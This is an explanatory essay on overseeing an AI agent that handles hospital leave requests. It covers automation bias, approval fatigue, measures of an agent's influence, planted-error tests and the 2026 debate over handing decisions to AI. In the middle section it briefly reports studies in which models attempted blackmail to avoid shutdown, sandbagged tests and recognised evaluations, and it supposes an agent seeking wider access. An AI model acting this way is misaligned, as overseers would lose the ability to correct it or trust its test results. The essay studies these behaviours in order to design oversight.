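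Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision makers adopting the same algorithm. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that these decision makers can do worse overall, even if the algorithm is better than every alternative each of them had, because they all make the same errors.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think critics have exaggerated the danger of algorithmic monoculture. Critics often object that a person whom a shared algorithm rejects once will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however many algorithms employers use. In their example, two firms take turns to hire one candidate each from a pool of three, and candidate C has a one in three chance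 of getting no job whether or not the firms share a ranking. C comes last in two of the six possible shared rankings and gets no job in twelve of the 36 possible combinations of separate rankings.

This calculation treats every ranking as equally likely. It can reassure someone who knows nothing about an algorithm's biases, but not a part-time nurse who knows how the agent is biased. Hedden and Raghavan also concede that several different algorithms can correct one another's mistakes, while a single one tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate. If every battalion's agent recommended the same sort of captain for staff college, the Army would never learn how other sorts would have done. Combining many algorithms into one could solve this, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it is practical.

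Their strongest argument for a shared algorithm is that its biases may be easier to find and remove. The leave figures support this only in part. In one hospital, chance typically moves the number of approvals by about seven, so nobody there would notice four missing approvals. Across 1,000 hospitals, chance typically moves the total by only about 224, so a shortfall of 4,000 is unmistakable. The developer could then correct the bias in every office at once. But somebody has to collect the figures from all the hospitals, and a director looking only at local records has no reason to think anything is wrong.

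Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect without a shared flaw. An army wants all its units to read the leave rules the same way, so identical answers from different offices are a concern mainly where the rules allow a choice.

Telling copies of a model to vary their judgments may not help much. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* also describes 2026 experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models played coordination games. The models kept making similar choices even when the game rewarded them for differing, while human players began to make different ones.

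### Working hours

An adjutant can read only so many files in a day, which limits how much business the post can handle. Some matters go to other officers or never become paperwork. An agent can work through the night and, if the organisation pays for it, handle hundreds of matters at once.

An agent's greater capacity can make the work fairer. A tired adjutant may skim the last ten files on a Friday, while an agent can give each file the same amount of processing. Capacity does not by itself create more leave requests, but people tend to produce more paperwork when it takes less effort. Ward managers may start sending the agent small disputes that they used to settle informally, and the agent can follow up on every one.

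A director's time for review does not grow with the number of drafts an agent produces. A director with an hour to review drafts can spend 90 seconds on each of 40, but only nine seconds on each of 400. Management researchers use the term span of control for the number of subordinates one manager can effectively supervise. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error.

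### Where the agent has the advantage

An adjutant's phone calls and corridor conversations usually leave no trace, whereas an organisation can log everything an agent opens, writes and sends. Someone can check the log to see whether the agent opened a nurse's file before summarising it, which is hard to establish with a human adjutant. These records are useful only if someone reads them. Dykstra adds that a log is evidence of the events it records, not of intent, justification or missing context. For example, it will show that the agent put a request last but not why, and the agent's own explanation may be inaccurate.

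Software can also enforce the limits of an agent's authority, although the same leave system could stop an adjutant from approving leave. An agent can act only through the channels the organisation connects to it. An adjutant who is locked out of the system can still ask a clerk in person to make the change, while an agent can try this only if it has email or another way to reach the clerk.

A commander may put off removing a decent but overbearing adjutant who would have to move a family or lose a pension. Replacing an AI agent causes it no hardship in the ordinary sense, but it can be difficult because the office depends on the agent. After two years, perhaps the two clerks who used to build the night roster by hand have left and nobody remembers how to do it. The director can still switch off the agent, but weeks of confusion would follow. Switching to another copy of the same model would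 be easier, but the copy would have the same habits.

An organisation can also limit an agent's memory to keep it from gaining the influence of a long-serving chief clerk, although an agent that forgets may repeat orders, as happened at the Stockholm café. The agent's earlier work also stays in the files after its memory is cleared. A new agent that reads its predecessor's summary describing a nurse as "frequently absent" may repeat the phrase, and so may the nurse's manager. To remove the old agent's influence, someone would have to go back to the original records.

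### Influence with and without ambition

Ainsworth wanted to control his department and fought anyone who interfered. An AI agent could gain influence without seeking power. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the assistant gains influence when the superior studies the options less.

In his essay *The Death of Judgment?*, the law professor Thomas A. Smith considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgment (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency*, 2026). Following that advice is often rational. But people who follow it throughout a career may lose the ability to judge for themselves, especially if their institution requires reasons only when they depart from the recommendation. Smith thinks urging people to be more independent will not solve the problem, because each decision to follow the advice was sound.

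He also warns that a system that prepares the record can determine which questions officials consider, before they exercise any judgment. Suppose an agent files twelve complaints about exhaustion on Ward 6 as leave requests. The director decides each request sensibly but never considers whether the ward needs another nurse, and a review of the twelve decisions would find nothing wrong.

For Smith, the case for resisting advice, even when it is better, depends on whether someone is deciding for themselves or for others. People who decide for themselves can weigh how much they value making their own choices. An official decides for others, who have a claim to a decision from an office that can answer for it. He argues that a judge who uses a machine's analysis must therefore adopt it as their own, "not merely sign it". By the same reasoning, a director who refuses a nurse's leave should be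 able to explain the refusal without asking the agent.

Some agents might also seek power. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Tomašev and colleagues say most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they point to studies in which models deliberately underperformed on tests or recognised that they were being evaluated. These results come from controlled settings rather than ordinary offices. An agent might also seek wider access simply to finish its work, for example if the hospital tells it to clear a backlog of leave requests and more permissions would help.

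The two problems need different safeguards:

| Safeguard | If the agent seeks power | If people defer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions that software enforces | Block many of the actions it would need | Do little, since summaries and drafts are permitted |
| Behaviour tests before appointment | Help, unless the model recognises the test | Do little, since a good result encourages trust |
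| Logs the agent cannot edit | Help if someone reads them | Show what it did, but not how far people relied on it |
| A second model from another developer as a check | Makes cooperation between the two less likely | Helps only if people look into disagreements |
| A decision-maker who records a view before seeing the agent's | Makes a slanted recommendation easier to notice | Keeps the person in the habit of judging |
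| Staff who regularly do some of the work without the agent | Make it easier to remove | Preserve the skills the office would need |

Most technical work on agents concerns the first four safeguards. The last two take up staff time and make the agent look less efficient, so a busy office will probably drop them first.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about delegating authority to AI on a much larger scale. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, that many people at Anthropic believed humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once the evidence shows a machine is safer than a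 person, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical.

Executives at other companies had spoken against such a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with handing society over to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted people to have agency over the future.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, he said people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

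Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He called the first "a terrible idea" and said his view of the second was mixed, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more AI agency in such work is "clearly desirable in many cases" and would save many lives. He also accepted that companies might need to slow or stop some uses to limit job losses, and that AI should not develop its successors too autonomously.

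Anthropic's CEO accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) suggests that he and his rivals may disagree less than it sounds, since OpenAI's Sam Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month.

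Commentators disagreed about whether the reply settled the matter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) calls the Axios framing uncharitable and finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. But he thinks no AI company has a better plan than a handover, even though most of their leaders know it is unwanted. Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argues that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

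Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that much of the industry expects AI to take over institutions, whether or not the industry wants this. The essay presents his own views, not necessarily OpenAI's, and is based on a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball doubts that a takeover is inevitable because people who expected one would have predicted far more unemployment by now, given what AI can already do. He conceded that he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI begin to beat human competitors.

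Amodei's distinction is clear for a cancer drug, which people can test before deciding whether to allow it. It is harder to apply to administration, where preparing decisions is part of governing. An agent that summarises leave requests and drafts the replies is performing tasks, but it can also largely determine who gets leave.

Another part of Amodei's reply fits this case better. According to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, he wrote that people may want to take part in some activities even when AI does them better, so that they continue to understand and control important matters. A hospital director, for example, could read some of the leave files in full each month and decide those requests without the agent's summary.

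## Detecting and reversing a growth in influence

An organisation can't tell from permission records alone whether an agent administrator has gained influence. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, describe automated systems that prepare, filter or route decisions and so "shape outcomes without formally making them". An agent can do all of this without exceeding its permissions, and every entry in its log will look proper. To notice a change in influence, the organisation also has to look at what people do with the agent's work.

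### Five measures of influence

| Measure | Definition | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | Drafts that people send unchanged, as a share of the agent's drafts for letters that went out | Software compares each draft with the letter |
| Sole-source share | Facts that reached the director only through the agent, as a share of the facts behind a decision | A clerk goes through ten recent decisions with the director each month |
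| Exceptions | Additions to the agent's grant that are still in force | Compare the current grant with the original |
| Lost tasks | Tasks that nobody on the staff can still do without the agent | Record who last did each task unaided, then ask that person to do it again |
| Mistaken orders | Messages that recipients thought they had to obey, as a share of those that gave no order | Ask a sample of recipients |

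The adoption rate is the easiest measure to collect, but its definition needs care. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to study 75 health professionals in New York, who used AI drafts 19.4% of the time. The system had drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Counting unneeded drafts can make adoption look low even if staff send every useful draft without edits.

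*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that many studies of AI drafts also measure edit distance, the amount of change between the draft and the final message. Edit distance can mislead in an administrative office, because adding "not" before "approved" is a small edit that reverses the decision. The comparison should count changed decisions separately from changed wording.

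For the sole-source share, a fact counts as independent only if the director got it from a source that did not rely on the agent for it. If a ward manager tells the director that a nurse is often absent, but learned this from the agent's summary, the director still has only one source.

A count of exceptions can hide how broad each one is. One broad exception in a hospital agent's grant could matter more than a dozen narrow ones. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything, and the share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

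A hospital could adapt the Army's command climate surveys to find out whether staff mistake the agent's messages for orders. Under AR 600-20, active-duty units must run these surveys at 60 days and then every year. The surveys are anonymous, and the results leave out any subgroup with fewer than five respondents. A survey also needs at least 16 responses, so a hospital with twelve ward managers would have to include other staff. The hospital should ask the same questions about messages from the director's human secretary, since people may treat anything from that office as an order.

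The hospital needs figures for all five measures from before the agent starts work, or from its first weeks. Without them it can tell that the agent has a lot of influence but not whether that influence has grown.

### Six months of rising adoption

Suppose the leave agent drafts 400 letters a month for the hospital director, Dr Osei. In January she sends 280 of them unchanged, an adoption rate of 70%. The rate rises to 78% in February, 85% in March, 91% in April and 95% in May. In June she sends 388 unchanged, or 97%.

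Call a draft faulty if Dr Osei would change it after reading the file carefully, and assume she leaves sound drafts alone. Then:

```
adoption rate = 1 - (share of drafts that are faulty × share of faults she catches)
```

Suppose 150 of January's drafts were faulty and she caught 120 of the faults. At least three versions of June would produce the 97%:

| | Faulty drafts | Faults she catches | Faulty letters sent | Adoption rate |
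|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 150 | 120 (80%) | 30 | 70% |
| June, better agent | 15 | 12 (80%) | 3 | 97% |
| June, less attentive director | 150 | 12 (8%) | 138 | 97% |
| June, some of both | 40 | 12 (30%) | 28 | 97% |

Dr Osei corrects twelve letters in every scenario for June, so she can't tell from her corrections which scenario she is in. If the agent has improved, she still has real authority, because she would catch most drafts she disagreed with. If she has stopped reading, the agent settles 138 matters in ways she would have changed.

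The mixed case is probably the most common and the hardest to notice. Staff receive about as many faulty letters as in January, so complaints stay level while her checking gets much worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it oversight saturation when agents outpace their human reviewers, and warns that it can exist long before any particular failure.

Adoption has risen for good reasons in real offices. In the New York study, use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as staff refined the model's instructions. But people also approve things for reasons unrelated to quality. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

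Dr Osei's review times alone can't show whether she is reading the drafts, since good drafts take less time to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest also looking at whether review time increases with the complexity of the work. If she spends eight seconds each on a simple request and a disputed one, she probably isn't reading either of them.

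### Three tests that tell the explanations apart

#### Planted errors

Someone outside Dr Osei's office puts 20 drafts with known errors among the agent's real drafts and counts how many she catches. The count measures her attention directly, however good the agent's drafts are.

The planted errors should resemble real ones. The tester can reuse drafts that she corrected in January, with new names and dates. These are slightly too easy, because she has already caught the errors once, so a low score is more informative than a high one. The tester should spread the 20 errors over about three months. If the agent has improved and makes only 15 real errors a month, planting all 20 in one month would more than double the number of errors and might make her more alert. The mail system must hold every planted draft, even if she approves it.

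Anthropic ran a large test of this kind. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

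The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Dr Osei. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check that would replace most of these prompts. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for a hospital office, but the decline within a session is a reason to plant some errors late in the day.

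#### Blind comparison with human drafts

To measure the agent's quality separately, the hospital can give the same 40 requests to the agent and an experienced clerk. It can then put the drafts in the same format, remove the names, and ask someone who doesn't know who wrote each one to mark the faults.

Dr Osei should not be the only judge, and a personnel officer from another hospital would be a better choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which writing with a chatbot shifted people's opinions towards those the model suggested. After six months of reading the agent's letters, Dr Osei may prefer its way of handling requests without knowing why.

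Judges may also recognise the agent's style. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals judged ten replies by a model and ten by doctors. They correctly identified the model's replies 73% of the time and the doctors' 50% of the time, an average of about 62%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

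Old correspondence provides an easier comparison. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with what doctors had written in 146,000 patient-portal messages. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions, or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. A hospital could similarly run its agent on leave requests from the year before the agent arrived and compare its replies with those on file. The filed replies can't reflect the agent's influence, although the leave rules may have changed since.

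#### A week without the agent

For one week, Dr Osei and her staff handle about 100 requests themselves. The agent still prepares recommendations, but the system hides them until the week is over. The hospital then compares the agent's recommendations with the human decisions.

If the agent has improved by learning what she would decide, her own decisions should nearly always match its recommendations. If she has merely been signing its drafts, the two will often differ. Her judgment may have weakened from disuse, so somebody else should review the disagreements before anyone blames the agent.

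The same week shows which tasks people can no longer do without the agent. Work will be slower and some replies will be late, so the hospital should not schedule the week at Christmas and should keep the agent available for emergencies.

If every fault in the example affects the decision itself, the three tests should give roughly these results:

| Test | Better agent | Less attentive director | Some of both |
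|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| Faulty agent drafts found blind, out of 40 | 1 or 2 | 15 | 4 |
| Matching decisions, out of 100 | 96 | 62 or 63 | 90 |

The results will vary by chance, but the first two columns differ enough for small samples to distinguish them. If the hospital runs only the second and third tests, it could easily mistake the mixed case for a better agent. It needs the planted errors to see that Dr Osei has stopped catching most faults.

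Any of these tests can also do harm. Mitchell and colleagues point out that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer may reuse the results to judge performance. Dr Osei should know that errors will be planted, but not when, and the results should be used only to change the agent's post or her workload. Setting a target would also make the measure unreliable. If the board tells her to keep adoption below 90%, she can meet the target with trivial edits, such as moving a comma in forty letters.

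### What research shows about people who supervise AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. People with this bias may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow wrong advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

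*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, measured how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. The experts first estimated whether the share of tumour cells in an image was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments they switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times (about 7% of all assessments). The AI was right in some of the 560 assessments, so the rate of introduced mistakes when it was wrong must have been higher than 7%. Time pressure hardly changed how often the experts made these mistakes but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

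Not every study finds the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that did and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their own jobs. This is somewhat reassuring about a director who knows her wards and has to live with the roster. But when she has forty letters to sign before going home, she is in a similar position to the online workers, who were trying to finish many small tasks quickly.

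Approval fatigue is much the same as the consent fatigue that NIST warns of. It builds up as users keep clicking "approve", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but people apparently look harder at one proposal for a whole job than at a long series of small requests.

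Several sources from 2026 show how often people let agents act without review, nearly all of them about software:

| Source | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) | Claude Code sessions of users who joined after 19 September 2025 | New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them in over 40% |
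| Anthropic | Claude Code settings and sessions in mid-2026 | 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off |
| Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* | 33,596 code changes proposed by agents on GitHub, a site for sharing software | 61% had no recorded review |
| *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) | 290 reports about agents and files | User review was a factor in 105, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking |

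The 61% mostly reflects which projects use agents. In projects that received changes from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that 29% of the agents' changes had no review, compared with 35% of the people's. By their figures, a human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's. However, humans were the only reviewers for about 17% of the people's changes and only 6% of the agents'.

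Experience also changes how people supervise. In the Anthropic data, new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users may have stopped approving each step and instead watched the agent, stepping in when something looked wrong. This works better for a programmer, who can see a test fail, than for a director, who gets no signal when a summary leaves something out.

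One response to approval fatigue is to have software do the checking. In Anthropic's planted-error test, its automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Willison agrees that constant approvals don't make people safe, but notes that the check still let 11% through. The check looks for destructive or irreversible actions. A slanted summary of a leave request is neither, so the check would do little about the kind of influence Dr Osei has to worry about.

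### Remedies and their costs

If the tests show that Dr Osei has stopped reading the letters, telling her to concentrate is unlikely to help for long. She needs fewer letters to check, or a different way of checking them. She could let fixed forms go out without her and decide 40 of the remaining requests each month before seeing the agent's draft. At five minutes each, these would take her a little over three hours. Mitchell and colleagues recommend committing to a decision first because people who see a recommendation beforehand tend to agree with it. They add that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI, so Dr Osei may well resent the arrangement.

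#### Fixed terms and renewal by a new head

If an agent's authority expires after six months, someone must decide whether to renew it. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, would also review that authority after a model update, an incident or a change in how often people override the agent. He treats each increase in autonomy as a new authorisation, even if the agent has done well. Under this approach, the rise from 70% to 97% should prompt a review before the six months end.

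Renewal takes a few hours, and the work stops if everyone forgets to do it. People can also start to renew without thinking. Claude Code users treat plans and prompts differently, so Dr Osei would probably do better to write a one-page description of the whole post than to tick "keep" beside forty permissions.

A new director should also review the grant before renewing it, much as a new Army commander reviews the grants made by the previous one. A director who has never worked with the agent has no habit of trusting it. But if the agent prepares the director's briefing, it will supply much of the information the director uses to judge it. Reading original files for the first two weeks would help, though few new directors have the time.

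There is little evidence for fixed terms. In a master's thesis, *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI*, Buiting (2026) designed a scheme for reviewing and revising an agent's authority, with a versioned record of each decision. Practitioners at the IT company CGI helped evaluate the scheme, and Buiting found that it depended on arrangements that organisations often had only partly in place. Buiting did not test whether such reviews reduce an agent's influence over time.

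#### Rotation between different models

The Army reassigns adjutants after a year or two, and a hospital could replace the model behind its agent on a similar schedule. This would break up habits and help test whether the model affects decisions. If approvals for part-time staff jump in the week of the change, the model was probably affecting them.

A single hospital can usually detect only large effects, because chance alone affects the approval rates. With 200 requests decided under each model and about half approved, chance typically moves the difference between the two rates by about five percentage points.

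Rotation also puts a heavy burden on the hospital, which has to test each model, rewrite instructions and put up with new kinds of mistakes. The next model may be worse than the last, or share its biases. Mitchell and colleagues cite work on rotating human reviewers between tasks to prevent fatigue, but no one seems to have published a trial of rotating models to limit their influence.

#### A second route to the director

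If the agent sorts Dr Osei's mail, it also handles any complaints about itself. Staff need a way to send her messages that the agent can't read, delay or summarise.

An Army inspector general is an officer or civilian who hears complaints, investigates and inspects on a commander's behalf. Under AR 600-20, soldiers and civilian employees have a right to present complaints to the inspector general. Commanders must permanently post a notice of this right on bulletin boards, and a new commander must update it. The Department of the Army normally assigns inspectors general to divisions and larger headquarters, so a soldier whose complaint never gets past the battalion adjutant can take it to an office outside the adjutant's control.

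The regulation also covers details that a hospital might overlook. The inspector general's office should be somewhere busy, where a visitor won't stand out, and not in or next to the headquarters. Its staff may not share open office space with anyone else. Only the commander writes the inspector general's evaluation, so other staff officers can't use it to punish an unwelcome finding. Inspectors general also may not set command policy or recommend adverse personnel action, which limits the risk of creating another powerful administrator.

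A hospital could give this job to a senior nurse for half a day a week, with a separate phone number and mailbox. Some of that time will go on complaints that have nothing to do with the agent. The regulation shows how to design such a route but contains no figures on how well it works. A complaint route helps only people who know something is wrong, so the person who hears complaints should also pull a few files at random each month and ask the nurses concerned whether the summaries were fair.

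#### Separate keepers for logs and permissions

Ainsworth both kept the War Department's records and decided who could read them. An organization could avoid this concentration of power by having one person keep the agent's logs and giving another the authority to change its permissions, with neither working in the office that uses the agent. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that nobody oversee an agent if they benefit from having its work approved. For example, a manager whose backlog the agent clears is a poor choice to report slanted summaries.

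The separation takes some staff time and slows down legitimate changes. A small clinic may have only one person who understands either system, so a neighbouring clinic might have to hold the logs. The arrangement should make tampering harder, but it won't stop Dr Osei from relying too heavily on honest drafts. Holmström warns that work can go unchecked when it passes through several people, because each assumes that someone earlier has checked it.

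#### Staff who can still do the work

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as an automated system does more, which leaves them less ready to take over when it fails. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) proposes a similar loop, based on programmers' own accounts. When reviewers have more code to review, they review it less deeply and learn less from it, so their later reviews get worse. The paper presents this as a theory for others to test.

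Regular practice is the obvious remedy. If clerks handle 20 of the 400 monthly requests without the agent, at 15 minutes each, they spend five hours a month on them. The 20 should include some difficult cases, since someone who practises only on simple ones won't be much help in a difficult week. The clerks should also take turns, so that the hospital doesn't lose the skill when one person leaves.

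These five hours are easy to cut when the budget is tight, but the other remedies depend on them. A director who finds that the agent has too much influence can withdraw its delegated authority only if somebody else can take over the letters immediately.
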